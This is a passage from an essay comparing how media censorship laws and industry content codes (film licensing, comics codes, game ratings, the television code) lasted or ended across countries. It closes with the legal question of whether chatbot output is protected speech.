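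Gomez may be right about companies of Disney's size, but a small station owner could not easily pay for such a case. The ruling also came three weeks after the midterm elections. By then, *The View* had gone without candidates for months, and ABC had put Kimmel's interview with Talarico on YouTube instead of television, though Talarico still won his Senate seat.

AliKhan's order rests on retaliation, so a court could accept all of it and still uphold the scarcity argument. ABC's petition about *The View* challenges that argument more directly by suggesting that the equal-time statute itself would fail First Amendment review today. In May the FCC (2026) invited public comment on the petition, including that question. It had received more than 77,000 comments by July, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). The petition appears to be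 still pending, and the January notice remains in place.

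## The same media under other constitutions

If few early restrictions on films, comics and games survive in the United States because of its courts, similar rules should have lasted longer in countries where judges had less power to overturn them. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Until 2010, nobody in France could bring a constitutional challenge to a statute already in force. Canada has had a constitutional bill of rights only since 1982. Germany's constitution protects free expression but expressly allows laws that limit it to protect young people.

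### Britain's fire law and film

Early film stock burned so readily that a strip jammed in a projector could catch fire within five seconds. A fire at a Paris charity bazaar in 1897 killed perhaps 140 people, and one at Newmarket in 1907 alarmed the British press. Local rules varied at the time, according to Williams (1997) in *The Cinematograph Act of 1909*. London insisted on fireproof projection boxes, while Birmingham and Glasgow had no special rules for film shows. Parliament then required anyone showing inflammable film to the public to hold a yearly licence from the county council, from January 1910. The Act's title mentioned only safety, and MPs dropped an amendment that would have covered non-inflammable film.

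But the Act let councils grant licences "on such terms and conditions and under such restrictions" as they chose, and it did not limit those conditions to fire. Before the Act passed, Walter Reynolds, the London County Council's expert on cinema safety, told a trade paper that councils could refuse to renew the licences of venues that had put on undesirable shows. Williams considers this control over programmes an unintended result of the Act.

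Judges set the limits of the licensing power in a series of cases that Lord Denning described in the Court of Appeal's *Regina v. Greater London Council, Ex parte Blackburn and Another* (1976). In 1911 they let London forbid Sunday opening, which had nothing to do with fire. Councils then added conditions against indecent films. Courts ruled that a licensing authority could not leave the choice of films to three justices, in 1916, or to the British Board of Film Censors, in 1921. In 1924 a court let councils rely on the board's decisions as long as they could overrule them, and that arrangement has lasted.

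According to the BBFC, as the board is now known, the film trade set it up in 1912 because councils were imposing widely varying standards. The board had no legal existence, but Parliament recognised it indirectly in 1952 by requiring councils to keep children out of any film marked as unsuitable for them by the council or by "such other body" as its licence named. In 1975 the board saw 417 feature films and refused 17, five of which it passed after cuts.

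After *Burstyn*, American judges asked whether a state could justify making exhibitors get permission, while British judges asked only whether a council had stayed within its powers. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corpn* (1947), reported by the ICLR, a cinema company challenged a ban on under-15s at Sunday shows and lost. The court held that judges should interfere only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, and councils rarely fail that test.

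The licensing system lasted longer than the danger that prompted it. Manufacturers stopped making nitrate film in the early 1950s, but Parliament kept council licensing in the Cinemas Act 1985 and the Licensing Act 2003. The Compendium of Cultural Policies notes that councils still make the final decision on whether a film can be shown.

The system could be lax, however. In 1973 the board refused a certificate to *More About the Language of Love*, but the Greater London Council licensed it anyway. A jury took twenty minutes to convict the exhibitors of indecency. A London couple went to court to get stricter censorship, whereas American lawsuits over film censorship usually came from distributors who wanted less of it. Denning thought the existing censorship had "proved totally ineffective" against imported pornography, and his court ruled that the council was applying too lenient a test.

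### Three laws against comics

In 1949 Canada's Parliament made it a crime to print or sell crime comics, after a campaign by the MP Davie Fulton, who called them "a real menace to the youth of this country" (Bleeding Cool, 2017). The offence covered any publication made up largely of pictures of real or fictitious crimes, or of events connected with them. That definition was at least as broad as the one that led a court to strike down Los Angeles County's ordinance in 1959, but no Canadian court struck down the law.

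Police and prosecutors lost interest in Canada's crime comics offence. The last case to cite it involved a Calgary retailer in 1987, according to *Crime Comics (Still) Illegal in Canada* (2016) by the CBLDF, an American group that defends comics sellers. Bob Tarantino, a lawyer quoted there, suspected that police would laugh at anyone who reported the sale of a crime comic. Canada's Charter of Rights had allowed judges to annul the offence since 1982, but only if somebody brought them a case. In 2017 the government put the offence on a list of "obsolete" and "redundant" provisions that also included duelling and pretending to practise witchcraft, Global News reported. Parliament removed it in December 2018, after 69 years, through *An Act to amend the Criminal Code and the Department of Justice* (2018).

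Britain's *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955* applies to picture stories about crime, cruelty or horrible incidents that are likely to reach children and would tend to corrupt them. After *Winters*, an American court would probably have found that test too vague. Parliament dealt with that vagueness by requiring the Attorney General's consent for every prosecution.

The Act is close to a pure example of a dormant rule. The Attorney General seldom consented to prosecutions. Five months after the Act took effect, the Home Secretary had received one complaint, according to Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament's debates. Prosecutors brought two cases in the next nineteen years, both in 1970 (Hansard, 1974). By the end of 1982, the Director of Public Prosecutions had received 48 referrals in 27 years. Both completed prosecutions had ended in convictions, and a third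 was outstanding (Hansard, 1982). Parliament first passed the Act for a limited period, then made it permanent in 1969. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, still lists the offence.

France's July 1949 law on publications for young people is still active because a permanent commission applies it. Fernández Sarasola (2012) traces the law to an unlikely combination of Communists hostile to American imports and Catholics worried about morals. The Vichy regime had set a precedent with a 1943 circular on children's reading. French campaigners also knew Wertham's work, some of which a journal had translated by 1946.

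The original text banned children's publications from showing banditry, lying, theft, laziness, cowardice, hatred or debauchery in a favourable light. In 2011 legislators replaced that list with one that includes pornography and content likely to incite discrimination, drug use or violence. CNLJ's *Bon anniversaire !* (2019), an interview in a French review of children's books, prints the two versions side by side. In it, the commission's president, Laurence Marion, says that comics of the kind that worried people in 1949 would seem harmless today. If the original wording had stayed, the law might now look as odd as Canada's.

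Publishers must send the commission (CSCPJ) two copies of every children's publication. It received 8,302 French books in 2025, examined 100 and decided to contact publishers about 11, according to the CSCPJ's *Statistiques 2025* (2026). In 2009 it examined 1,780. Its 16 voting members include publishers and authors, and it cost the state about €3,300 in 2023, not counting staff time, according to the CSCPJ's *Rapport d'activité de la Commission de surveillance et de contrôle des publications* (2026).

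The commission can only advise. The interior minister decides whether to ban sales to minors, including sales of publications meant for adults. Ministers issued 11 banning orders in 2005 and 13 in 2006, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 456*. Since 2011 publishers have had to sell pornographic magazines in plastic wrappers marked as off limits to minors, and the commission attributes the drop in its referrals to that change. In 2013 it recommended 15 first-time bans and the minister issued none, according to the Ministère de la Justice (2023).

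The power came back into use in July 2023, when the minister banned the sale to minors of *Bien trop petit*, a novel for teenagers by Manu Causse, because of its explicit sex scenes. Perroud and Tricoire (2023), in *Une police de la littérature jeunesse ?*, called this the first ban of its kind on a book for adolescents. They seem to have missed a July 2019 order, recorded in the CSCPJ's *Rapport d'activités 2018-2020* (2023), against a book for young readers that the commission thought stigmatised non-Muslims.

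Perroud and Tricoire, both lawyers, object that the law has no procedural safeguards and that the order against Causse's book does not record his arguments. Their free-expression group and the French human rights league sued to annul the order and planned to challenge the statute itself. French administrative judges had reviewed individual bans for decades, but their review could not remove the minister's power to issue new ones.

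It is hard to tell how much the law changes what children read. Some publishers knowingly refuse to deposit their books, and by the end of 2020 the commission had not sought to prosecute any of them. The commission, which runs the system, still believes that the mere possibility of a check encourages discipline. Marion, who also helped run it, thought the law, along with a shared sense of what childhood is, had probably helped make children's publishers careful.

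### Rules on games and videos

Germany extended an older law to games. A federal board, created under a 1953 statute on publications harmful to young people, keeps a list of works that nobody may sell to minors, advertise freely or display where children can see them. In 1984 it listed its first computer games. It listed one of them, *River Raid*, partly because it saw the fighter-jet game as paramilitary training for children. *River Raid* stayed on the list until 2002, and *Doom*, listed in 1994, stayed until 2011.

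These reversals did not weaken the statute. A listing now lapses after 25 years, and owners of old games can also ask for removal. Since 2003 the board has not been able to list a game that already has an official age rating. Because outdated listings can be removed one at a time, a publisher with a complaint about one game has less reason to challenge the whole law.

The Federal Constitutional Court considered the law in 1990, in a case about a pornographic novel. It annulled the novel's listing because officials had not properly weighed artistic freedom against the protection of minors. But it accepted that legislators could act against a danger to young people before scientists had proved that the danger existed. In *Brown*, the US Supreme Court held that California bore the risk of that scientific uncertainty, and ruled against the state.

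South Korea's shutdown law took effect in November 2011 and barred under-16s from online games between midnight and six in the morning. Game companies and parents challenged it, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014 by seven votes to two. The court treated the law mainly as a limit on business, on children's general freedom and on parents' rights. It considered the burden modest because the law covered only certain games, ages and hours.

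By then teenagers were moving to mobile games, which the law in practice did not restrict. In a 2017 evaluation, Changjun Lee and colleagues found that the shutdown law had made no practically significant difference to how much adolescents used the internet. In 2021 the law and Microsoft's new account system together restricted *Minecraft*, a children's game, to adults in Korea, which embarrassed the government. The legislature abolished the shutdown from January 2022. Under a separate scheme, parents can still ask companies to block their children's accounts at chosen hours.

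China banned the production and sale of game consoles in 2000, but unofficial importers kept supplying them. The government relaxed the ban in Shanghai's free-trade zone in 2014 and lifted it nationwide in 2015. By then most Chinese players used computers and phones.

China's limits on children's online gaming have become stricter since 2007, when the government required games to cut minors' rewards after three hours of play. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes on most days, and since September 2021 they have been allowed to play only from eight to nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that the 2019 limit had reduced heavy gaming. Their data did not separate children from adults, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed. They did not study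 the 2021 limit.

Greece tried to stop illegal gambling in 2002 by banning electronic games in public places, including internet cafés. Officials could not easily tell a gambling machine from a harmless one, so the ban covered both. A court in Thessaloniki soon dismissed a case against café operators, finding the ban unconstitutional, but the statute remained. The European Commission sued, and in 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban broke the rules on free movement of goods and services. Greece still kept the ban, so in 2009 the same court fined it €3 million, plus €31,536 for each further day of delay. Greece replaced the law in 2011.

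The Greek government had also failed to notify the Commission of the draft ban. EU countries must notify it of draft technical rules so that other members can object to barriers to trade, and national courts may not enforce an unnotified rule against individuals. Britain had also failed to notify its Video Recordings Act 1984, and nobody noticed for 25 years.

Parliament had passed that Act after a panic about violent films on home video. The Act made it an offence to sell most videos without a classification from the film board, or to sell them to anyone below the stated age. It exempted most video games, though not those showing gross violence or sex. When Westminster council tried to license arcade games as film exhibitions, the House of Lords ruled against it in *British Amusement Catering Trades Association v Westminster City Council* (1988), because the cinema laws covered shows and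 not games.

In August 2009 British officials discovered that Britain had never notified the European Commission of the Video Recordings Act 1984. Prosecutors dropped pending cases, and industry groups asked shops to keep following the ratings. Parliament re-enacted the same text in January 2010, after the government had notified the Commission, and judges later refused to reopen old convictions. The Act had been legally fragile from the start because of a missed procedural step that had nothing to do with speech. EU governments still have to notify draft rules on online services, so a national AI rule that went further than the EU AI Act could fail in the same way.

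### How much the courts explain

| Rule | On the books | Use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British film licensing | 1910 to now | Routine | Still in force |
| French youth publications law | 1949 to now | Routine checks, few recent bans | Still in force |
| Canadian crime-comics offence | 1949–2018 | Dormant by the end | Parliament repealed it |
| German listing of harmful media | 1953 to now | Routine | Still in force |
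| British horror-comics Act | 1955 to now | Three prosecutions by 1982 | Still in force |
| British Video Recordings Act | 1984 to now | Routine, except for five months | Still in force |
| Chinese console ban | 2000–2015 | Widely evaded | Government lifted it |
| Greek games ban | 2002–2011 | Some prosecutions | EU court ruled against it |
| Chinese limits on playing time | 2007 to now | Stricter since 2019 | Still in force |
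| South Korean shutdown | 2011–2021 | Routine, on computer games | Legislature repealed it |

No rule in the table ended because a court found that it violated freedom of speech, which fits the theory that American courts made the difference. The six oldest rules have lasted about 450 years combined, and only Canada's has ended. That is a rate of 0.22% a year, the same as for ordinary laws, but the exact match is luck, since one more repeal would double the rate.

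The four game rules adopted since 2000 have a very different record. Three have ended in about 53 combined years in force, a hazard rate of 5.6% a year, which is not far below the 7.6% for American film boards after *Burstyn*. Recent game rules have therefore tended to be short-lived even where free-speech law played no part in ending them. Korea's law covered one way of playing and China's console ban one kind of machine, and players switched to others.

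The sample is small and leaves out forgotten local bans, and including them would probably shorten the rules' average lifespan. The countries also differ in more than judicial review. China's government does not face independent courts or an opposition that could win an election by promising to repeal its rules. Britain's film trade could tolerate one national board, while American distributors had to make different cuts for six states.

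The United States provides a better-controlled comparison. Its film censorship boards began to close only after the Supreme Court changed its position on film, though the industry was the same and the public much the same as before. Broadcasting rules lasted under the same Constitution. Together with the foreign cases, this makes it hard to argue that early restrictions end quickly regardless of what courts do.

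Canada shows the limits of the argument. After 1982 its judges had roughly the power that American judges had used against crime-comics laws, but Canada's crime-comics offence remained law for another 36 years because hardly anyone enforced it. Without *Winters*, the American state laws on crime magazines might have ended up like Britain's 1955 Act, which is still law but appears mainly as a line in the prosecutors' guide.

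Britain and California are the closest match. Since 2012 it has been an offence for British shops to sell a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone under that age. California passed a broadly similar law for the most violent games in 2005, but it never took effect. Even without such a law, American shops were already turning away most under-17s who tried to buy games rated 17 and over.

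## Industry codes adopted to avoid legislation

The American shops that turned those teenagers away were following age ratings that no law required them to enforce. The games industry had introduced the ratings in 1994, while senators were threatening to set up a federal ratings commission. The ratings are an industry code, a set of content or safety rules that an industry writes and enforces on itself. Film studios, comics publishers and television stations had adopted codes earlier, also when legislation looked likely.

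### What a code is worth

Suppose a bill would cost an industry $200 million a year in lost sales and has a 40% chance of becoming law. Its expected cost is $80 million a year. If a code would head off the bill and cost the industry only $30 million a year, in products that firms drop or tone down, the industry should adopt it. In general, a code pays when

*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the yearly cost of the code, *p* is the probability of legislation and *L* is what the legislation would cost. The same sum applies to AI companies that publish safety frameworks while legislators are debating bills.

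Few codes remove the threat of legislation completely. If this one cut the chance from 40% to 10%, the expected saving would be 30% of $200 million, or $60 million, which is still twice its cost.

Courts matter because a law costs an industry little unless judges let it stand. If judges would block nineteen out of twenty such laws, the 40% chance falls to 2% and the expected cost to $4 million. Legal fees of $3 million per fight would raise the total to only about $5 million. The code would then cost the industry more than it saves. Yet both the Comics Code and the game ratings continued after court rulings against such laws. By this reasoning, the Code should have lapsed soon after 1959, when California's judges struck down Los Angeles County's comics ordinance, and the ratings soon after *Brown* in 2011.

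Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed a fuller version of the threat model, using pollution as their example. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for stricter rules, and if they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Firms clean up voluntarily when the cost of organising is neither very high nor very low. If it is so high that consumers would never organise, firms have no reason to clean up. If it is very low, firms may not clean up either, because satisfying the campaigners in advance would cost too much.

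They tested the model on US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that were then unregulated. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, the study's measure of the threat of regulation, even after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join.

Under some conditions, voluntary measures in their model leave both firms and consumers better off than a lobbying fight would, since consumers could have campaigned but chose not to. But the model assumes that these measures are binding, like a cleaner production line already built, whereas a publisher can abandon a content code at any time. Jacobs cites Richard Randall, who studied film censorship in the 1960s and thought self-regulation would shrink to a minor part of public relations without government threats or strong private pressure.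 The LSE Media Policy Project's *Credible Threats?* (2012) describes a similar pattern in Britain, a recurring cycle of threats and bluffs between Parliament and the press, which Lord Justice Leveson hoped to end after seven national disputes over press regulation.

### Why a code needs an enforcer

A code can benefit an industry as a whole and still collapse, because each firm does better by quitting while the others comply. If the industry above has twenty equal firms, the code costs each of them $1.5 million a year. Suppose one firm quits, and this raises the chance of legislation by two percentage points. The industry's expected loss rises by $4 million, but the firm that quit bears only a twentieth of that, $200,000. Quitting therefore saves it a net $1.3 million a year, unless someone can impose a larger loss on it.

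Hollywood took more than ten years to find a penalty for breaking its own rules. A citizens' group in New York had reviewed films since 1909, partly to keep the government from doing so, but the state set up a censorship board in 1921. The studios responded in 1922 by forming a trade association and hiring Will Hays, the Postmaster General, to run it. The association issued a list of subjects to avoid in 1927 and a full Production Code in March 1930, drafted with the help of a Catholic publisher and a Jesuit priest.

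*Censorship and Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia article, describes the Code as advisory at first, and studios competing for audiences during the Depression often ignored it. In 1933 and 1934 Catholic leaders organised a boycott of indecent films, which threatened ticket sales more immediately than any bill. The studios then set up the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, one of Hays's assistants, and agreed to release nothing without its seal. They also agreed to pay $25,000 whenever one of their affiliated cinemas showed a film without the seal.

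Comics publishers went through the same sequence faster. They adopted a code in 1948, the year of the first wave of local bans, but only a minority joined and nobody outside the group enforced it. It had almost no effect by 1954, when they wrote a new one that distributors were willing to back.

| Code | What prompted it | Enforcement point | Penalty | Lifespan | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood's Production Code | State censors, then a Catholic boycott | Cinemas owned by the studios | $25,000 fine; no access to the main cinemas | Written 1930, enforced 1934–1968 | Studios replaced it with age ratings |
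| Comics Code | Local bans and Senate hearings | Distributors and wholesalers | Comics went unsold | 1954–2011 | Publishers left one by one |
| Television code | Proposals in Congress to review programmes | The broadcasters' own code board | Loss of a seal that stations displayed | 1952–1983 | Broadcasters dropped it after an antitrust suit |
| Game ratings | Senate hearings and a bill | Console makers and retailers | No console release; few shops would stock the game | 1994 to now | Still in use |

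Three of these four codes have ended. Including the film ratings that replaced the Production Code in 1968, the five codes have run for about 212 years combined, so their hazard rate is 1.4% a year. That is about six times the rate for ordinary laws but well below the 7.6% for film boards after *Burstyn*. The sample favours codes that worked. Counting the comics code of 1948, Hollywood's list of 1927 and the Production Code's four unenforced years as three more failures raises the rate to about 2.7%.

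Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, identified five factors that may explain why some codes succeed: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and the structure of the industry. The enforcement column in the table mostly reflects industry structure. A few cinema owners, wholesalers or console makers can enforce a code on hundreds of smaller firms, but they also face antitrust challenges.

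### Paramount and the end of the Production Code

Studio ownership of cinemas gave the Production Code its force. A government monograph, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), concluded that refusing a seal to a major independent film would immediately make it a financial failure, because none of the 2,800 cinemas that the large companies controlled could show it. Breen's office seldom needed to refuse a seal, because it could offer one in exchange for small cuts. According to the foreword of the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934), nearly all American films and most foreign films shown in the country followed the Code.

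Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, argues that film censorship was a business matter as well as a question of free expression, and that the Code office kept order in Hollywood and held off government control. The office also saved money, because a producer who settled an objection with Breen before filming was less likely to have to make different cuts for Ohio, Kansas and New York later. The existing state boards kept working throughout, so the Code probably prevented only new boards and a federal censor.

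In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court held that the big studios had broken the antitrust laws. In 1945 five of them had interests in about 17% of American cinemas, but in cities of more than 100,000 people at least 70% of the cinemas that showed new films first had ties to them. After the ruling, the five studios gave up their cinemas over roughly a decade. The case was about competition, but it also removed the means of enforcing the Code, because a cinema owner with no studio parent had little reason to turn down a profitable film for lacking a seal.

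United Artists tested the new situation in 1953 by releasing *The Moon Is Blue*, the comedy that Kansas banned, after Breen's office refused it a seal. The film did well. In 1955 the company did the same with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, and the next year the studios' association changed the Code to allow films about drugs. In 1966 MGM, one of the Code's founding companies, released *Blow-Up* through a subsidiary that had not signed up to the Code.

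Other changes weakened the Code in the same years. After *Burstyn*, new censorship laws were less likely to survive in court. Television was also taking away the family audience, so studios had more to gain from films that television would not show. These causes are hard to separate using Hollywood alone, but comics make a useful comparison. Comics publishers also lost customers to television and saw a court remove the legal threat, but their wholesalers stayed in place, and their code lasted another half-century.

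By the mid-1960s, state and local governments had begun trying to classify films by age instead of banning them. Courts rejected the early attempts as vague, and in April 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas ordinance for that reason but left room for a clearer one. Faced with this new threat, Jack Valenti, by then head of the industry's trade association, abolished the Code that November and introduced four ratings: G for everyone, M for mature audiences, R for films that children could see only with an adult, and X for films closed to them.

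The change reduced what the industry demanded of film-makers, since the association would no longer approve or reject a film's content, but the bargaining continued. Stephen Farber, who served on the ratings board for six months, wrote in 1972 that the board sometimes suggested changes to a script before filming began (Jacobs). A producer who had promised a studio an R rating had good reason to accept the changes.

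### The television code and the family viewing hour

The television code's own penalties were weak. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade body, put the code into effect in March 1952, after a senator had proposed a national citizens' board to review programmes. A station that broke the code could lose the right to display the NAB's seal but could stay on the air. The code had more force when the FCC, which decided on every station's licence, wanted the same thing.

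In 1974 congressional committees pressed the FCC to act on sex and violence on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three networks and then the NAB. The next year the NAB added a family viewing policy to its code. Stations were not to show entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience in the first hour of the networks' evening schedule or in the hour before it.

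Unions of writers, directors and actors sued, along with Tandem, the company that made *All in the Family*, which CBS had moved to a later slot. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), Judge Warren Ferguson of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled for them. He found that the FCC had privately pressured the networks and the NAB into a policy they did not want, with no public notice or record.

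Ferguson did not decide whether the family hour was a good idea and said he had no authority to end it. Stations could keep it if they chose it independently. Officials could make suggestions, but they violated the First Amendment when they backed them with threats. He also blamed the networks and the NAB, because the code had taken decisions away from the individual stations that held the licences. He held that the networks and the NAB might owe damages but that the government was immune.

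The Ninth Circuit set the judgment aside in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979) because the claims should have gone to the FCC first. So the agency judged its own conduct, and in 1983 it concluded that Wiley had done nothing unlawful.

Ferguson's distinction is a problem for the threat model, because a code is most useful to an industry when officials are making a believable threat, which is also when a court is most likely to treat the code as government censorship. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1963 against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. In 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it repeated that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. A senator who openly says he will propose a bill faces less legal risk than a regulator,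 because he has no licence to withhold and the bill would still have to pass in public. So the hearings that produced the comics and game codes were less open to such a challenge than the family hour was.

The television code ended because of its advertising rules, not its rules on sex or violence. In June 1979 the Justice Department sued the NAB over the code's limits on advertising minutes per hour, its limits on the number of breaks and back-to-back announcements, and its ban on advertising two unrelated products in one commercial shorter than a minute. The government argued that these rules restricted the supply of advertising time and competition over formats. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene held the two-product ban unlawful, and the NAB agreed to give up all three kinds of rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) made the settlement final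 that November.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) stated that the suit did not affect the rest of the NAB's code and that each station could still set its own advertising limits. The NAB nevertheless dropped the whole code in January 1983.

One likely reason is that the advertising rules had made the other rules worth keeping, since stations that all sell fewer minutes can charge more for each one. The threat model should therefore include *B*, the benefit a code brings its members apart from avoiding legislation, so that a code is worth keeping when *C* < *p* × *L* + *B*. The settlement cut *B* sharply, and *p* was also falling at the time because the FCC was losing interest in regulating programmes.

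### Game ratings after the threat had gone

Senators held hearings on violent video games in December 1993, and one of their main examples was *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game with gory endings. A bill introduced in early 1994 would have created a federal commission to oversee ratings unless the industry created its own system. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) began rating games that September. Console makers will not license an unrated game, and most large retail chains will not stock one.

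Under this arrangement, a change of rating could cost a publisher millions of dollars. In 2005, the board changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* from M, for players 17 and over, to adults only because of a hidden sex scene. Large retailers stopped selling the game, and its publisher, Take-Two, lost roughly $25 million on returned copies.

Getting shop assistants to refuse to sell to a 14-year-old took longer. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops alone to test this. In *FTC Survey*, the retailers' trade association recalls that the first results unpleasantly surprised it.

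| Survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| October 2005 – January 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| November 2010 – January 2011 | 13% |
| April – June 2012 | 13% |

The 2008 figure comes from an FTC release that Levy reposted in *Undercover Shoppers Find It Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games*. The FTC published the 2012 results in 2013.

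The series somewhat overstates the improvement because the last two surveys covered only chains. In 2005 the FTC tested 306 branches of national sellers, where children succeeded 35% of the time, and 100 local or regional shops, where they succeeded 63% of the time. The fairer comparison is therefore between 35% and 13%, which is still a large fall. Nobody knows how much small independent shops improved.

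Store policy seems to matter a great deal. In the 2012 survey, Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried, although both products were meant for the same ages. The ESRB says it works with a council of retailers on their sales policies and audits shops twice a year with its own undercover shoppers. The FTC reported that, among all the chains in 2012, children could buy explicit CDs 47% of the time, R-rated DVDs 30% and R-rated cinema tickets 24%.

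The steepest fall in game sales to children came between 2003 and 2008, when states were passing laws against violent games and courts were blocking all of them. Judged only by their chances in court, these laws gave retailers little reason to change. But retailers may not have been sure the industry would win, and enforcing the ratings also helped its case. Industry lawyers were telling judges that voluntary ratings made legislation unnecessary, and this was more convincing when shops enforced them, so a law's chance of surviving depended partly on how well the code worked. Scalia accepted the lawyers' argument in *Brown*.

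*Brown*, decided in June 2011, provided a test. The share of children who could buy an M-rated game was 13% both in the FTC survey before the decision and in the next one, about ten months after it. But each survey was small. The FTC recorded 278 attempts to buy games in 2010–11, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the surveys could have missed a slight drop in enforcement. A year is also a short time for stores to dismantle staff training and till prompts. The FTC does not appear to have published a comparable survey since, and shops matter less now that people download most games.

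Better evidence is that the board still exists, fifteen years after the legal threat largely disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the code costs little (a low *C*) and has large other benefits (a high *B*). A rating costs a publisher little compared with the budget of a big game, and an M rating does not stop adults from buying. Ratings also protect console makers and store chains from angry parents, however courts rule on state laws. In the example above, once judges had cut the expected cost of legislation to $4 million, a code costing $30 million would survive only if its other benefits exceeded $26 million. A code costing $3 million would be worth keeping for the remaining legal threat alone.

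The Comics Code was expensive to follow, at least for publishers of crime and horror, but individual publishers could not easily leave. Wholesalers kept refusing comics without the seal long after 1959, because they had local reputations to protect and made most of their money from other magazines. The Code weakened from the 1970s, when specialist comic shops began buying from distributors that did not require the seal. Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. DC and Archie, the last large publishers to use the seal, dropped it in early 2011.

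The threat model therefore predicts whether industries adopt codes better than it predicts how long the codes last. Industries adopted all four under threat of legislation, but how long each code lasted depended more on whether a company the publishers didn't control was still able and willing to block products.

### Rules that no legislature could pass

A private code can ban content that courts would not let a legislature ban. The Comics Code of 1954 prohibited vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead, and barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. Stories could not portray police, judges or government officials in ways that might create disrespect for established authority, and good always had to triumph over evil. Los Angeles County's ordinance attempted far less and still lost in court.

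The Comics Code's ban on the words "horror" and "terror" in titles hurt EC, the publisher of *The Vault of Horror*, the most, and the publishers who adopted it were EC's competitors. EC gave up its horror and crime titles and tried to sell tamer ones. In 1955 its owner, William Gaines, wanted to reprint a science-fiction story in which an astronaut refuses to admit a planet of robots to a galactic republic because the orange robots oppress the blue ones. The last panel shows that the astronaut is black, and the Code's administrator, a former magistrate, objected to it. Gaines threatened to go to the press and printed the story unchanged. He then stopped publishing comic books but kept *Mad*, which was outside the Code because it had become a magazine that year.

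Gaines could have gone to court if a state official had made the same demand, but he had no such recourse against the industry's own code. The number of comics on sale more than halved within about two years, although television and trouble among distributors also contributed. Hollywood's Code was also restrictive. Jacobs quotes its 1930 text, which banned any portrayal of sexual relationships between black and white people, and concludes that self-regulation may restrict as much as government does, or more.

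Defenders reply that an industry can quickly change a code that turns out to be wrong. The National Association of Broadcasters' *The Television Code* (1976) was the nineteenth edition in 24 years. New York's crime-magazine law, by contrast, lasted 64 years. The film industry has also changed its ratings in response to complaints. It renamed the M rating because parents thought it was stricter than R, added PG-13 in 1984, and in 1990 replaced X, which pornographers had taken over, with NC-17.

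The Comics Code changed little for many years, then changed quickly in 1971. That year a federal health agency asked Marvel for a story warning children about drugs. Stan Lee wrote one for *The Amazing Spider-Man*, but the Code's office refused to approve it because the Code did not allow any depiction of drugs. Marvel published the three issues without the Code's seal and sold them without difficulty. Within months the publishers rewrote the drug clause. They had already lifted the ban on vampires and werewolves earlier that year.

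But by then the Code had gone seventeen years without a major revision, and the first publisher to defy it successfully over drugs was one of the two largest. Hollywood's association likewise dropped its ban on drug films after a distributor had made money from one. It could have amended its ban on interracial relationships just as freely, but kept it from 1930 to 1956. Codes seem to adapt quickly when a powerful member loses money by them, and slowly when the harm falls on people outside the association.

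## When an AI rule restricts speech

A state law that bans chatbots from discussing a subject raises a First Amendment question if a chatbot's answers are speech, which courts have not settled. A company can train its chatbot to avoid the same subject without raising that question. Much AI law doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's answers are speech. A ban on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) restricts whoever makes and posts them, and a disclosure law makes a company publish statements in its own name.

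### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the output of the chatbot, which ran on a large language model (LLM). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

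Her ruling was narrower than that line suggests. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the point again later. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also let Garcia argue that the app was defective in its design, but not in the ideas it expressed. The two sides settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

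Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks Conway was plainly wrong. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues from the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The man who sued wanted a copy of *Peking Review*, and the Court protected his right to read it without asking whether its Chinese publisher had any First Amendment rights. Barthold concludes that the origin of a text does not matter.

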